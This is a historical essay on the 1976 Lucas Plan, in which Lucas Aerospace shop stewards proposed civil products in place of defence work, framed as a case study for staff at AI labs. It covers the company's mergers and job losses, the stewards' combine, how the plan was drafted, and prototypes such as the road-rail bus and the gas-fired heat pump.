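# The Lucas Plan and whether AI lab staff could redirect their employers' work

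## Lucas Aerospace and its shop stewards before 1974

The Lucas Plan was an alternative corporate plan for Lucas Aerospace, a British maker of aircraft equipment that earned about half its income from defence and was cutting jobs. The firm's shop stewards, workers elected by union members to represent them at work, wrote the plan and published it in January 1976. It proposed about 150 civil products that the company could make instead, but management never adopted the proposals. The plan is relevant to frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, because it is a well-documented case of technical staff proposing what an arms maker could build instead. *Socially Useful Production in the Defence Industry* (McLoughlin, 2017) draws on ministers' letters to the stewards and declassified government files.

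Staff who object to what their employer makes can respond with refusal, which means declining certain work or demanding that the employer drop it, or with redirection, which means proposing in detail what the employer should make or research instead. *The Lucas Aerospace workers' campaign* (Elliott, 1977) gives an example of refusal from Australia, where building workers imposed "green bans" on office blocks and other projects that they thought bad for the environment. Such a ban needs no drawings or budget, and it stops construction if enough people stay away. A new product needs engineering, buyers and money for tooling and development, so staff cannot bring it about merely by withholding their labour. They need the support of the people who control the capital, or of others with capital of their own.

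The Lucas Aerospace Combine Shop Stewards Committee stated openly in its *Corporate Plan* (1976) why it was trying to redirect the company's work. Its first priority was to protect members' right to work if the aerospace industry shrank further, and its second was to make sure that some of the new products would be useful to the community at large. McLoughlin judges that the stewards did want disarmament, but less than they wanted to win control over production.

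### What the company made

Lucas Aerospace could claim to be the largest designer and manufacturer of aircraft systems and equipment in Europe. It built the parts that start an engine, feed it fuel, generate electricity on board, keep ice off the wings and move the control surfaces. Roughly half its turnover came from engine fuel systems. The company did precision engineering in small batches, and Elliott counted 2,000 skilled engineers, designers, draughtsmen and technicians among its staff, with expertise in hydraulics, pneumatics, control engineering and aerodynamics.

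Much of this equipment could go into civil or military aircraft. Lucas supplied the supersonic airliner Concorde and its Soviet rival the Tu-144, the Airbus A300B and the Lockheed TriStar. It also supplied the Anglo-French Jaguar and the Multi-Role Combat Aircraft, a joint British, German and Italian project that became the Tornado. By McLoughlin's figures, an estimated 43% of output went to military aircraft and a further 7% to other defence work. In 1973 the company set up a separate unit, Lucas Defence Systems, whose products included electrical equipment for Britain's main battle tank.

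Lucas Aerospace was one division of Joseph Lucas (Industries), a far larger and profitable group that sold mostly to the motor trade. The stewards put the group's workforce at about 80,000. The group's directors could invest elsewhere. In March 1974, its management told the *Investors' Chronicle*, in a remark that Elliott reprinted, that it was determined to concentrate its major capital projects overseas and to leave Britain "more or less on a care and maintenance basis".

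### A company formed by state-backed mergers

The division was only a few years old. Its core was Rotax, a Lucas subsidiary that had made aircraft equipment since before the Second World War. In 1968, according to Grace's Guide, an online history of British industry, Rotax took over a rival aircraft equipment plant at Coventry and moved most of its operations to Hemel Hempstead. The next year it bought the aircraft electrical business of English Electric. The guide's *Joseph Lucas (Industries)* also lists the purchases of Vactric Control Equipment, Premier Precision and H. M. Hobson at about the same time. In 1971 the group put all of these into one company, Lucas Aerospace Ltd.

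The state encouraged the process. Harold Wilson's Labour government had created the Industrial Reorganisation Corporation in 1966 to promote mergers that would make British firms larger and more competitive, and Grace's Guide's *Industrial Reorganisation Corporation* credits it with supporting more than 50 of them. Smith, in *Socially Useful Production* (2014), writes that government grants through the corporation supported the Lucas acquisitions. At least one payment was a loan. According to a minister's written answer in Hansard (1970), the official record of Parliament, Lucas received £3 million in November 1969, unsecured and at 10¾% interest, repayable after two years or, if Lucas preferred, after four. The minister added that the company intended to keep its various sites open when it took the money.

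In 1970 Rotax closed its second-largest factory, at Willesden in north-west London. This is apparently the closure that Laurence Pavitt, a Labour MP, raised in the Commons that December. He said that 700 men at Rotax's Chandos Road factory were losing their jobs, most of them his constituents, and that the team had won the Queen's Award less than a year before. The minister replied that the firm was short of both civil and military orders and was concentrating on its other factories (Hansard, 1970).

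Many Lucas workers had voted Labour and believed its promises of technological modernisation. They came to see "rationalisation", the official word for merging firms and closing surplus plants, as a policy that used public money to put them out of work. From then on, the stewards were wary of even friendly Labour ministers. They later called their organisation "as much the child of Harold Wilson" as of the company.

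### The job losses

Two outside shocks made matters worse. The first came in 1965, when the Labour government cancelled the TSR-2, a British strike and reconnaissance aircraft. Its costs had far exceeded estimates, and the government judged that it would not sell well enough abroad. Lucas had used the project to enter new fields of aircraft technology, and much of that business then withered, according to the company's official history, published in 1978. The history also says the decision immediately halved the British aircraft industry, but this is the view of a supplier aggrieved at losing work.

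The second was the collapse of Rolls-Royce, one of Lucas's main customers, in February 1971. Within three weeks the Department of Employment had reports of short-time working (reduced hours) among about 12,000 people at 25 factories that supplied Rolls-Royce with components, a minister told the Commons (Hansard, 1971). Lucas workers recalled that 2,000 of their colleagues in Birmingham, Liverpool and Wolverhampton lost their jobs "almost overnight".

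Sources differ on how much the workforce shrank. Elliott reports a fall from 18,000 in 1970 to about 13,000 in 1974. The official history records a cut from 18,000 to 15,000, and McLoughlin counts 5,000 people laid off between 1970 and 1975. These figures are consistent if the official history covers only the first part of the decline. The best estimate for the years when the stewards were working on their plan is 13,000. Doyle's *1976* (1988), an article for an Irish anarchist paper, gives more than 18,000 for the early 1970s, which is the number from before the cuts.

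The sources also disagree on how many sites the company had. McLoughlin says thirteen, and Smith and Elliott both say seventeen. Doyle says fifteen, as does Brian Salisbury, a former steward, in *Lucas Plan*, the MayDay Rooms archive's introduction to the stewards' papers. Seventeen is preferable because Elliott was closest to the events, writing in 1977 as an unpaid technical adviser to the stewards. Some of the difference may come from closures, or from counting neighbouring works as one.

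The job losses at Lucas were part of a wider decline. The stewards calculated that employment in British aerospace fell from 283,000 in 1960 to 195,000 in 1975. National unemployment passed one million in 1972 and kept rising. According to the official history, Lucas had been fair to everyone who lost a job. The stewards replied that this account made the job losses sound "remarkably effortless and painless".

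### Thirteen unions and one employer

Redundancy is the British term for dismissal because the employer is cutting the job. A worker facing it in 1970 would normally have turned first to a shop steward. Stewards were employees of the firm, not the union. They knew the work and the people, and they dealt with local managers week by week, while full-time union officials handled national agreements from outside the firm.

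The difficulty at Lucas Aerospace was the number of unions, which Elliott put at thirteen, counting manual and white-collar together. British unions had grown up around crafts and grades, so a toolmaker, an electrician, a draughtsman and a clerk in the same factory might belong to four different ones. The company recognised each union separately, meaning it accepted that the union bargained for a particular group of staff. Each was organised "vertically", in Elliott's word, from the workplace up to a national head office. The unions had an official umbrella body, the Confederation of Shipbuilding and Engineering Unions, but no official body joined the draughtsmen in Willesden to the machinists in Burnley on the basis that they worked for the same company.

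The Socialist Party's *When workers set out an alternative to job losses* says that the company took its decisions centrally, while the unions organised factory by factory. Salisbury remembered the result as "divide and rule". Managers could settle with one craft or one site and then hold the others to worse terms. They could also close a plant while workers at neighbouring plants had reason to keep quiet, because they might get the transferred work.

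The stewards responded by forming a combine, a committee that joins stewards from every site and every union in one company. McLoughlin dates the first meetings to 1969, the year of the big acquisitions, while Elliott dates the Lucas Aerospace Combine Shop Stewards' Committee to 1972. Both are probably right, since informal meetings could easily have taken three years to become a standing body. The committee met every quarter, at first at Wortley Hall near Sheffield. Each site sent an elected steward and had one vote, whatever its size.

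The combine sent its policies to the stewards' committee at each site as recommendations, which the committee could accept or reject. This protected the independence of the sites and the unions, but it also meant that the combine's authority depended entirely on whether members thought it useful. The company met the combine several times but never recognised it as a negotiating body. Formal bargaining stayed with the separate unions, some of which disliked having a rival. The combine still won disputes over pensions and over health and safety.

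The stewards' committee at one Lucas site did not represent all workers equally well, according to an anonymous reader who worked at Lucas from 1959 to 1990. In 2012 the reader left a long, bitter comment under a copy of Doyle's article on the website libcom, *1976* (2006). The reader wrote that skilled engineers dominated the committee, which agreed a production bonus that excluded the canteen women and the firemen on the grounds that they did not produce anything. The exclusion was not discussed at the committee's general meetings for about ten years. This is one person's memory of one workplace, which may not have belonged to the aerospace division. But most of the other testimony comes from stewards and their allies, who had less reason to mention such things.

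### The Burnley dispute of 1972

Burnley, in Lancashire, was the company's largest site. A pay dispute between its workers and management in 1972 was the combine's first large test.

According to Doyle, who gives the fullest account, the Burnley workers stayed out for thirteen weeks. The combine organised collections for the strikers and support meetings at the other factories. It also called short stoppages at plants where a halt would cost the company most and the members least in lost wages. Management had declared that it would not pay a penny extra, but it eventually gave way. Doyle puts the rise at 167% more than the one union officials had negotiated nationally, which taken literally means more than two and a half times as much.

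Smith instead says that management locked the workers out and that they then occupied the factory. The two accounts may describe different phases of one long dispute. Doyle was also writing to persuade readers that the stewards should have relied on industrial action and never on the Labour Party, and gives no source for the 167%. But Doyle and Smith agree on the central point, that Burnley won because workers at other Lucas sites took action in support.

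Doyle reports that pay and conditions improved across the company in the following years, and that local disputes ended quickly once the combine arranged sympathy action. Without this record, 13,000 people in thirteen unions would probably have paid little attention when the combine committee later sent round a questionnaire about new products.

Still, the Burnley dispute was only about how much Lucas paid. The company already accepted that it had to bargain over wages, but it had never agreed to bargain over what it made or which factories it kept open.

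### Why strikes did not save jobs

A strike hurts an employer that has orders to fill. In 1970 Rotax had too few orders, and a company that wants to cut jobs loses less when some of its workers walk out. The tactics that had won at Burnley were therefore weakest against redundancy, which members feared most.

Workers elsewhere in Britain were trying other methods. Some occupied factories due to close. Others held a "work-in", continuing production after the owners said they could no longer pay for it, as shipbuilders on the Upper Clyde did successfully in the early 1970s. A few groups took over their plants as co-operatives with government support. The Lucas stewards studied these cases and had doubts. A co-operative still had to sell in the market where the previous owner had failed, and, as Elliott put it, the workers often ended up exploiting themselves to stay in business.

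The combine's own first response was to set up a Science and Technology Advisory Service in 1974 as a warning system. The service drew on the expertise of members and sympathetic academics to examine new machines and processes as management introduced them. It was meant to look for hazards, faster working and skilled jobs being split into unskilled ones. The combine would then decide how to respond, up to and including "blacking", the union term for collectively refusing to handle certain work. The service was unusually technical for a shop-floor body, but it was still a way of refusing changes that management had initiated.

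The Burnley steward Danny Conway recalled in *The Redirection of Production* that "it was necessary to invent a different strategy." By then a Labour government was back in office and discussing defence cuts. Most of the combine's unions supported such cuts as national policy, although their own members at Lucas would be among the first to lose work. In November 1974 the stewards took the problem to Tony Benn, the industry minister.

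## How the workers wrote their plan, 1974 to 1976

### The meeting with Tony Benn

The stewards went to Benn to ask that Lucas Aerospace be included in Labour's planned nationalisation of the main aircraft makers. The combine's executive had already put the case to members in the newspaper *Combine News*. According to Wainwright (2016), in *What if the workers were in control?*, the executive argued that the state was their real employer anyway, and that under public ownership members could insist on making "socially useful products like monorails and hovercraft". Wainwright had written a history of the combine with Elliott in 1982.

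Elliott quotes a letter to Benn, sent before the meeting, in which the combine asked the government to ensure "worthwhile alternative work" and again suggested monorails. So the stewards were thinking about other products before they met him, though they still expected the government to find the work. McLoughlin dates the first drafts of the plan to 1972 and 1973. This is hard to reconcile with the plan's introduction, in which the stewards traced the idea of a company-wide plan to their meeting with Benn.

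McLoughlin writes that 33 delegates came to Benn's office in Victoria Street, while Salisbury, writing for MayDay Rooms, gives the number as 34. Some delegates sensed that senior civil servants and national union officials were irritated that the ministry had let them in. Gerald Kaufman, a minister in the same government, later mocked Benn for meeting any group of shop stewards that asked.

Benn told the delegates that he had no power to add Lucas Aerospace to the nationalisation proposals. He warned them to expect further cutbacks in military and aerospace projects, and he thought new projects would probably start less often even without cutbacks. He advised them to work out what else their members could make in a recession, and not to rule out "intermediate" technology, meaning simpler equipment that poorer countries could use. In his diary he called it "one of the most inspiring meetings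 I have ever attended". He recalled that other groups of workers had come to him only after their firms had gone bust, whereas this one had seen the problem coming.

His advice fitted the planning agreement, a policy that Labour was then promoting. A company would show the government its corporate plan and accept changes to it in return for tax concessions and regional grants. The unions would have some say in the negotiations, but management would write the first draft. The combine decided to write its own draft without the company, then take it to the government in the hope of getting money and bargain over it with management in the usual way.

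Not all delegates liked the idea. Some on the left called it collaboration with the employer, and some on the right thought trade unions had no business choosing products. Mike Cooley, a designer who chaired the local branch of the technical union TASS, argued that they could take part only if their plan challenged the company's profit motive and "talked in terms of social profit". By January 1975, McLoughlin writes, the combine's leaders were leaning towards workers' control and away from reliance on the state. George (1980), who was involved in the stewards' campaign, explains the change more bluntly in *Reply to Dave Albury on Alternative Plans*. He says the stewards had to create an alternative because Benn's wing of the Labour Party "failed to deliver the goods".

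### The letter to outside experts

The combine first looked for ideas outside the company. Salisbury recalls that it approached 180 outside bodies and received three replies. Elliott's account differs slightly, describing an open letter to 150 organisations and individuals in the environmental and alternative technology movements. Supporters of these movements promoted windmills, solar heating and other equipment they thought less harmful than conventional industry. The magazine *Undercurrents* printed the letter in September 1975.

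Elliott's figure is probably more reliable, because he published it within about two years. He also quotes Ernie Scarbrow, the combine's secretary, who said in February 1976 that "only from three sources did we get anything positive or useful." Others may have replied with nothing the stewards could use. By either count, about one approach in fifty produced a usable answer.

Scarbrow was disappointed because these people had been talking about alternative technology for years. But the letter was a poor test of what outside experts in general could offer, because it went mostly to one movement, and few of its members can have known what a Lucas factory could make. A hospital engineer or a bus company might have replied more usefully. *Alternative plans and revolutionary strategy* (Albury, 1979), a critique of the plan from the revolutionary left, describes the movement as mostly middle class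 and largely separate from the wave of militancy in the factories.

### The questionnaire and the list of machines

After this failure, the combine turned to its own members. It sent a questionnaire to every site through the stewards to ask for products that would meet a social need and that the workforce could make with its existing skills and equipment. Wainwright quotes two of the questions, "Are there any socially useful products which your plant could design and manufacture?" and "How could the plant be run by the workforce?" Salisbury says the stewards also wanted to know how people would make each product, so that new work did not strip them of their skills.

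The combine also asked each stewards' committee for an inventory of its factory, covering products, equipment, services, layout and workers' skills. Mick Cooney, a fitter at Burnley, remembered having to report the machine tools in his plant. He said the work forced them "to think as if we were planning" and "really made the shop stewards sit up". Stewards spent much of their time responding to management's decisions, and probably few had ever had a reason to list what a whole factory could do.

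The workforce came up with about 150 product ideas. The most obvious reason this worked better than the letter is that Lucas workers knew the company. An environmental campaigner could suggest a wind generator, but was unlikely to know that Lucas Aerospace had once made a small one and still employed specialists in aerodynamics. Someone at the right site would know both facts, and would also have practical know-how that nobody had written down.

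The questionnaire was also easier to answer, because a toolmaker was thinking of products for a factory he walked through every day, while an outsider had to think of one for a large and unfamiliar company. The toolmaker also had a job to protect, and a steward could come back the next week to ask for his ideas, whereas the combine could do little to chase 150 outsiders.

Elliott concludes that the lack of outside help did little harm because the workforce had more than enough technical expertise. Scarbrow called the plan "largely our own work", though Wainwright says the stewards also drew on ideas from sympathetic academics. The combine already knew these academics and could work with them over several months, so their help was very different from a reply to a circular.

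### From ideas to a draft

The combine set up a project team at each site to turn the list of 150 suggestions into a plan, and it called a mass meeting at Burnley to discuss the whole idea. Each site received technical reviews of energy, transport, economics and medical equipment, which covered the current state of the technology and whether a product was feasible. The teams tried to match each proposal to skills the workforce already had and to a need in the community, and assessed it on environmental grounds. They talked to potential customers, community groups and trades councils (local bodies that bring together branches of different unions) to find out what people needed.

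Stewards then presented their sites' ideas at the combine's quarterly meetings. Any of the 35 or so delegates could speak. Wainwright explains that once the sites had voted, delegates had to campaign for the result at their own sites. After several months the combine circulated drafts for discussion.

The stewards favoured products that several sites would have to make together. They worried that management might accept one project at one factory, which would give that factory a future and leave workers at the others resentful. This criterion came from their experience of a company that preferred to deal with them site by site, and was unrelated to how useful or profitable a product was.

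### Two trial runs in 1975

Before the plan was finished, stewards at two sites had to use the same approach in a hurry. In June 1975 management proposed to stop making industrial ball screws at the Rotax plant in Hemel Hempstead and cut 480 jobs. Ball screws are precision parts that turn rotation into straight-line movement, and they are used in both aircraft flaps and machine tools. Management said that the industrial ball screws were unprofitable and that sales had fallen.

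The stewards replied with 40 pages of market research. They pointed out that the company had spent £2.5 million on extra capacity five years earlier. Sales had risen from £100,000 in 1961 to £1.4 million in 1969–70, and the company had exported more than 70% of its output. The stewards blamed the later decline on poor marketing, and reported that the company had still not acknowledged some orders six months after they arrived. They forecast that, with better management, sales would reach £4 million by 1977–78.

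Lord Beswick, an industry minister, called the report "the most impressive piece of work from trade unionists I have seen". (Albury quotes this as praise for the corporate plan, but he dates it to June 1975, more than six months before the plan came out.) The stewards also called an overtime ban and a mass meeting of the plant's 2,000 employees, and threatened a work-in. Management reversed its decision and, according to Elliott, nobody lost a job. No one can say how much the research contributed and how much the threat of disruption did. The company already made ball screws and had customers for them, so it could back down without investing in anything new.

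The result at Marston Green in Birmingham is less clear. In October 1975 the electronics factory there lost work on the Multi-Role Combat Aircraft, which put two-thirds of its 400 jobs at risk. Stewards quickly drew up a "mini-plan" with ideas for telecommunications and for remote-controlled machines to do dirty or dangerous work. Elliott says the company then found other aerospace work for the factory, on control panels for the Soviet Tu-144 airliner. Albury, however, says the company asked for 45 voluntary redundancies and 37 people accepted at once. Both accounts could be true, but neither writer reports that the factory made anything from the mini-plan.

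### The launch and the length of the document

In a letter printed in Hansard (1978), Kaufman recalled that as a minister he met the combine in December 1975, before the plan was public, and advised it on how to take the plan forward. The stewards launched the plan in January 1976 at a crowded press conference upstairs in a Fleet Street pub. The *Financial Times* called it "one of the most radical alternative plans ever drawn up by workers". *The Engineer*, which Elliott describes as a fairly conservative management journal, credited the committee with "a great deal of detailed economic and technical homework".

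The best estimate of the plan's length is 1,000 to 1,200 pages, though accounts differ. Elliott, who had worked with the people who wrote it, says the complete plan consisted of five documents of 200 pages each. Other accounts describe six volumes of about 200 pages each, which would fit the six groups into which the stewards sorted the products. McLoughlin gives a figure of about 200 pages, which is probably the length of a single volume.

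Shorter versions have added to the confusion. The document that circulates most widely today is a 53-page summary by the Lucas Aerospace Combine Shop Stewards Committee. The committee also issued an eleven-page abridgement, *Lucas: An Alternative Plan*, as a pamphlet.

The combine never gave Lucas management the full text, only a general outline with details of twelve products. The stewards expected about half of the 150 proposals to be profitable. The rest were for things that people needed but that would not make a commercial profit. The stewards withheld the full plan because they thought the company would pick out the profitable half and ignore the rest. This was a sensible negotiating tactic, but it meant that the directors were judging a much thinner proposal than the one the workforce had written.

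### What the plan contained

The summary begins with a sober description of Lucas Industries' turnover, capital and growing investment abroad. The stewards wrote that the company treated its employees and society no worse than its international competitors did, and better than some of them. They then set out the aerospace division's skills and equipment and the economic trends that threatened it.

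The stewards sorted the proposed products into six groups:

- medical equipment
- transport vehicles
- braking systems
- energy conservation
- "oceanics", or equipment for work at sea
- "telechiric" machines, which an operator controls from a distance in places too dangerous for people

The stewards' market analysis was stronger on costs than on sales. The energy section, for example, included detailed cost assessments. The stewards looked largely to public bodies as customers, such as the National Health Service, local councils and the housing and transport departments, although they expected some products to compete on the open market. Elliott points out that this implied moving money from the Ministry of Defence to other departments. According to Salisbury, public money already paid for much of what Lucas made, and the combine argued that the state would do better to spend it on products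 that society needed than on redundancy payments.

The combine chose not to write a marketing plan. Most of its members did not accept that the market was a fair or effective way to decide what to make, and they regarded selling as the company's job. They also admitted that their own inquiries could not give a representative picture of what people needed. This was honest, but it left their case incomplete, because a health service that needed more equipment did not necessarily have the budget to order it, and the stewards had no power over that budget.

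The stewards began their training proposals by complaining that Lucas was doing very little to develop its workers' abilities, had no real apprenticeship programme, and was making "no attempt to employ women in technical jobs". They proposed retraining for manual and office staff, suitable courses, and better forecasting of the skills the company would need. If work ran short before the new products were ready, workers would spend the time in education instead of being dismissed.

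The stewards also wanted to change how people worked together. In an ordinary engineering firm, designers drew a part and sent the drawing to the shop floor for someone else to make. The combine proposed "closely integrated production teams", in which manual workers and technical staff would develop a product together on more equal terms. This was partly defensive, because employers were starting to subject designers and draughtsmen to work study, a practice of timing tasks and breaking them down that factory workers already knew well. The stewards also feared that computers would take over some skilled jobs and make the rest narrower and faster-paced.

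Mixed teams would have caused trouble among the workers, because the combine's thirteen unions guarded the boundaries between trades and each grade defended its place on the pay scale. The combine therefore proposed only gradual changes that every affected group agreed to. It hoped retraining would slowly make the divisions matter less.

### Jobs, control and disarmament

The peace movement later took up the plan as a model of arms conversion, which means moving a weapons maker's staff and machines to civil products. The stewards had given it some reason to do so, writing in the plan that cuts in defence spending were "both inevitable and desirable" even though about half of their company's work was military. Phil Asquith, a steward who belonged to the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, recalled that they decided to stop lobbying for military orders, which some of them had done before.

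Still, most of the plan makes better sense as a defence of jobs. Its subtitle was "A contingency strategy as a positive alternative to recession and redundancies". The combine lobbied for the plan from the start, but Elliott says its main strategy was to wait until the company announced redundancies. Members would be hard to rouse before then, but they would know that the plan existed and could "reach for it" when the time came. The combine did not expect Lucas to leave aerospace. It wanted to phase in the new products so that the workforce would stop shrinking and then grow. Lucas could probably have adopted the whole plan and still supplied parts for the Tornado.

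Some historians put control of production ahead of both. McLoughlin cites David Edgerton, a historian of Britain's "warfare state", the part of government that develops and buys weapons. Edgerton argues that the combine overlooked the warfare state at a critical moment because it was so intent on ousting Lucas's management and transforming the role of the shop floor. McLoughlin largely agrees, and adds that the social scientists who wrote about the combine explained the danger of military-industrial complexes more clearly than the workers did.

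George's article supports them. He lists what the plan had to achieve, including resisting job losses, extending collective bargaining to the organisation of work, and making the workforce's reactions harder for management to predict. Disarmament is not on the list. But George had a reason to stress power in the workplace, because he was answering critics on the revolutionary left, who cared most about it.

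The questionnaire is better evidence, because the stewards wrote it for their own members before anyone was arguing about the plan's meaning. Besides asking for product ideas, they asked how the workforce could run the plant, a question that someone interested only in saving jobs, or only in ending arms production, had no need to ask. The leading stewards probably wanted control most, while the threat of redundancy persuaded other people to listen to them. Their desire for disarmament was sincere and influenced which products they proposed, but they did not make the plan depend on it.

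### Who wrote the plan

*The Redirection of Production*, a hostile 1980 essay by Stuart Wise, David Wise and Phil Meyler, denies that ordinary workers wrote the plan. It calls the project "an affair between specialists, especially engineering draughtsmen", together with some junior managers and an elite of shop stewards. It says manual workers were much less interested and worried mainly about unemployment.

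The same essay reports that the questionnaire brought in "thousands of replies", which would be a large response from a workforce of 13,000. The reply count has no source and may well be wrong. Elliott describes the combine asking the stewards' committees for ideas, and the questions that Wainwright quotes are about "the plant" and "your plant". That wording suits a committee answering for a whole site better than an individual worker. There may have been only a few collective replies, each drawing on an unknown number of conversations.

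*The Engineer* reported in May 1976 that senior engineers, technologists and "shop-floor engineering workers" had spent hours of their own time evaluating the proposals. This is firmer evidence of wider participation because a management journal had little reason to flatter a union committee, though its reporter may have relied on what the stewards told him.

Technical staff almost certainly had disproportionate influence. Albury counts about 2,200 engineers, designers and draughtsmen, roughly one in six of the workforce. They were the obvious people to write feasibility studies. Albury argues that they also had grievances, since timed work, shift work and narrower tasks were spreading from the factory to the design office. The best-known figures also came from a small circle. McLoughlin says that Cooley and Scarbrow, who held two of the combine's main posts, were both from the Willesden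 site and both former members of the Communist Party. Wainwright describes the delegates overall as fairly conventional trade unionists, mainly middle-aged and male.

George rejected the charge of elitism and pointed out that eight of the fourteen members of a recent delegate committee were not white-collar workers. But that committee wrote a later document about factory closures, so its membership is weak evidence of who did the work in 1975.

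Elliott's account is the most convincing, partly because it is less flattering than one might expect from the combine's own adviser. He writes that the first year or so "mainly involved the Combine Committee", which consulted the workforce through local stewards. Interest varied from site to site. Elected representatives from the shop floor and the offices therefore directed the work, and they could draw on any member with an idea or a relevant skill. The workforce became directly involved in detailed proposals for each site only in a second phase, which Elliott dates from a teach-in at Burnley in July 1976, six months after the plan's publication. More than 200 Lucas workers attended.

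## The proposed products and what shop-floor knowledge added

Several of the best-remembered products came from the three outsiders who sent the combine useful ideas. Smith identifies them as Richard Fletcher of North East London Polytechnic, who proposed a vehicle that could run on both roads and railways; Meredith Thring of Queen Mary College, London, who suggested telechiric machines; and Elliott of the Open University, who sent ideas for renewable energy and for saving energy. The combine worked all of these suggestions into the plan.

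Mike Cooley, the plan's best-known spokesman, put more emphasis on the workforce. In *Acceptance speech*, his address on receiving the Right Livelihood Award in 1981, he credited it with an "incredible outpouring of creativity" within six weeks. The number of ideas justified that description, but the product he described at greatest length was the road-rail vehicle, and he never mentioned Fletcher.

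### The road-rail bus

Steel wheels grip steel rails poorly, so railway builders have to cut through hills and fill valleys to keep a line nearly level. Cooley put the typical cost of this work at £1 million per mile of track. A vehicle on rubber tyres can climb a gradient of one in six, so a line built for it could follow the shape of the land. The vehicle could also run on an existing branch line and then continue by road, which would suit country districts with few passengers.

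The idea was not new. Cooley said that Canadian engineers had put guide wheels on the front of an ordinary car body. TR News, an American transport research magazine, describes a system from the 1960s that lowered two sets of small rail wheels from a standard General Motors bus. The equipment weighed 2,600 pounds. In 1967 the Port of New York Authority was interested in using it for a link to Kennedy Airport.

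The combine's version used a small wheel that followed the rail and guided the vehicle. The driver could lift the wheel to go back on the road. The mechanism was close to work that Lucas engineers already did, since the company made the systems that move an aircraft's control surfaces in response to a signal. Cooley credits "one of our colleagues" with the mechanism, so it is unclear whether a Lucas worker or someone at the polytechnic thought of it.

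A small prototype worked, so the builders made a version with the guide mechanism inside the wheels. According to Smith, they did some of the work on "borrowed" company time and equipment. King, in *The Lucas Plan*, repeats the steward Phil Asquith's recollection that they used parts anyone could buy and that Lucas foremen pretended not to notice. Workers collected money around the factories to buy an old coach, and the polytechnic's workshop fitted it with the new steering.

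Cooley said that the coach ran perfectly on a railway line in Sussex. *Looking Back*, a socialist article that quotes at length from his book, places the test on the East Kent line. Both accounts may refer to the Kent and East Sussex Railway, a preserved line that crosses the county boundary. A photograph published by Coach and Bus Week also shows the coach at Bishops Lydeard station in Somerset in July 1980.

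The bus ran successfully on a quiet line, but harder questions remained. Many railways detect trains by the current that passes between the rails through steel wheels and axles, and a bus on rubber tyres does not reliably complete that circuit. An operator would also have needed to know how the bus would fare in a collision with a train and how long the guide gear would last in daily service.

The bus was most useful as publicity. It toured the country carrying other prototypes, including electric bicycles and small wind turbines, and led marches against unemployment. Smith reports some German interest but no commercial production in Britain. In 2008 the Japanese firms Hino Motors and JR Hokkaido tested a similar bus.

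### The heat pump

A heat pump works like a refrigerator in reverse. A fluid evaporates at low pressure and takes in heat from the outside air, even in cold weather. A compressor then squeezes the vapour, which makes it hotter, and the vapour releases heat inside the house as it condenses. The pump delivers more energy as heat than it needs to run because most of the heat comes from outdoors.

Most heat pumps use an electric motor. The one Cooley described used an engine burning natural gas, so the engine's waste heat could also warm the house. He said it gave 2.8 times as much useful heat as burning the gas directly, and about twice as much as driving the heat pump with electricity.

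An illustrative calculation shows how such numbers could arise. Suppose the engine turns 30% of the gas's energy into work, and the heat pump delivers three units of heat for each unit of work. Each unit of energy in the gas then gives 0.9 units of heat. If the system also recovers half of the gas's energy from the engine's cooling water and exhaust, the total is 1.4 units. That is 2.8 times as much as a gas fire that loses half its heat up the chimney, but only twice as much as a boiler that delivers 0.7 units. It is about 1.4 times as much as an electric heat pump would deliver if a third of the fuel's energy reached the house as electricity. Cooley's figures were therefore possible, but he was probably comparing his heat pump with a poor heater.

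The gas-fired heat pump suited a company that made fuel systems, pumps and small gas turbines, though the basic idea came from the Open University. Lucas built one at Burnley that used a flame instead of a compressor. The working fluid dissolved in a liquid, and the flame boiled it out again at high pressure. Engineers tested a 15-kilowatt prototype, enough to heat a large house. Some middle managers were keen because they hoped for a joint research grant from the Department of Energy, but no money came and the work stopped.

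Lucas did more with heat pumps than Cooley implied in his speech, though it never put one on sale. He said Lucas rejected heat pumps because they would be unprofitable and "incompatible" with its product range. Burnley workers then obtained a confidential report that American consultants had written for the company. Cooley said it forecast a market of about £1,000 million in the European Economic Community by 1986. He concluded that management would give up a market of that size to prove that it alone decided what Lucas made.

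### The hybrid power pack

A petrol engine produces little turning force at low speed, so car makers fit one big enough to get the car moving. Cooley reckoned that these engines were about four times bigger than they needed to be. An electric motor pulls hardest from a standstill. The power pack combined the two, so that a small engine could run steadily and charge a battery while the motor handled starting and hills. MPs who raised the power pack in Parliament described a small diesel engine and also asked about the plan's regenerative braking, which turns a slowing vehicle's motion back into electricity (Hansard, 1978).

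Cooley claimed that the power pack would halve energy consumption and cut toxic emissions by about 80%, but he gave no test results for either figure. Hansard (1978) records an MP citing both to the energy minister. Cooley said the power pack would save the fuel that ordinary engines waste in traffic jams, at red lights and when starting cold. If so, the saving would have been large for a city bus and much smaller for a car on a motorway.

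The designers also wanted the pack to last about 20 years, so they fitted larger bearings than usual and used bolts so that a mechanic could take it apart. When critics said that durable engines would destroy jobs, Cooley cited a report by the Battelle Institute in Geneva, which found that cars built to last 20 years would create 65% more work, much of it in repair. Owners would have to pay for that extra labour, however, which might have hurt sales.

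Cooley does not say who first suggested the hybrid. Lucas had the skills for it, because Aerospace made generators and control equipment and other parts of the group supplied electrical components to the motor trade. The group was also already working on electric vehicles. According to Commercial Motor's *Electric power is the way ahead*, its programme began around 1970, when engineers needed a vehicle to test a new battery in. By February 1975, almost a year before the plan came out, Lucas had a battery bus that held the world distance record for its type, as Commercial Motor's *On the road with a record breaker* reported.

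Lucas later developed hybrids. A speaker quoted in Commercial Motor's *Plea for three way MCW bus* said in 1979 that the company had a one-ton hybrid with prototypes on the road. In *The Lucas Hybrid Electric Car*, Harding, Phillips and Hammond (1983) described a five-seat prototype with a projected range of about 40 miles in town on its battery alone. Its engine could either generate electricity for the motor or help turn the wheels directly. Lucas may have drawn on the stewards' proposal, but this is hard to establish because its own programme had been running for so long.

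### The hobcart

The hobcart was a small, low vehicle, like a go-kart, for children with spina bifida, a condition present from birth that can leave the legs weak or paralysed. Cooley's book says that workers from the Wolverhampton plant visited a centre for these children before the plan began and were horrified to see that they could move about only by crawling. Mike Parry Evans, a senior aerospace designer, worked on the cart with a doctor, a physiotherapist and a health visitor. He took a clay mould of a child's back so that the seat would give proper support.

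Wikipedia's *Hobcart* instead credits Dr Steven Perry of Albrighton in Shropshire, who had two children with spina bifida and designed the cart in the late 1960s. The entry has few sources, but Albrighton is a few miles from Wolverhampton, and Perry could have been the doctor in Cooley's account. If so, the idea may have come from a parent, and Lucas workers may have helped to engineer it.

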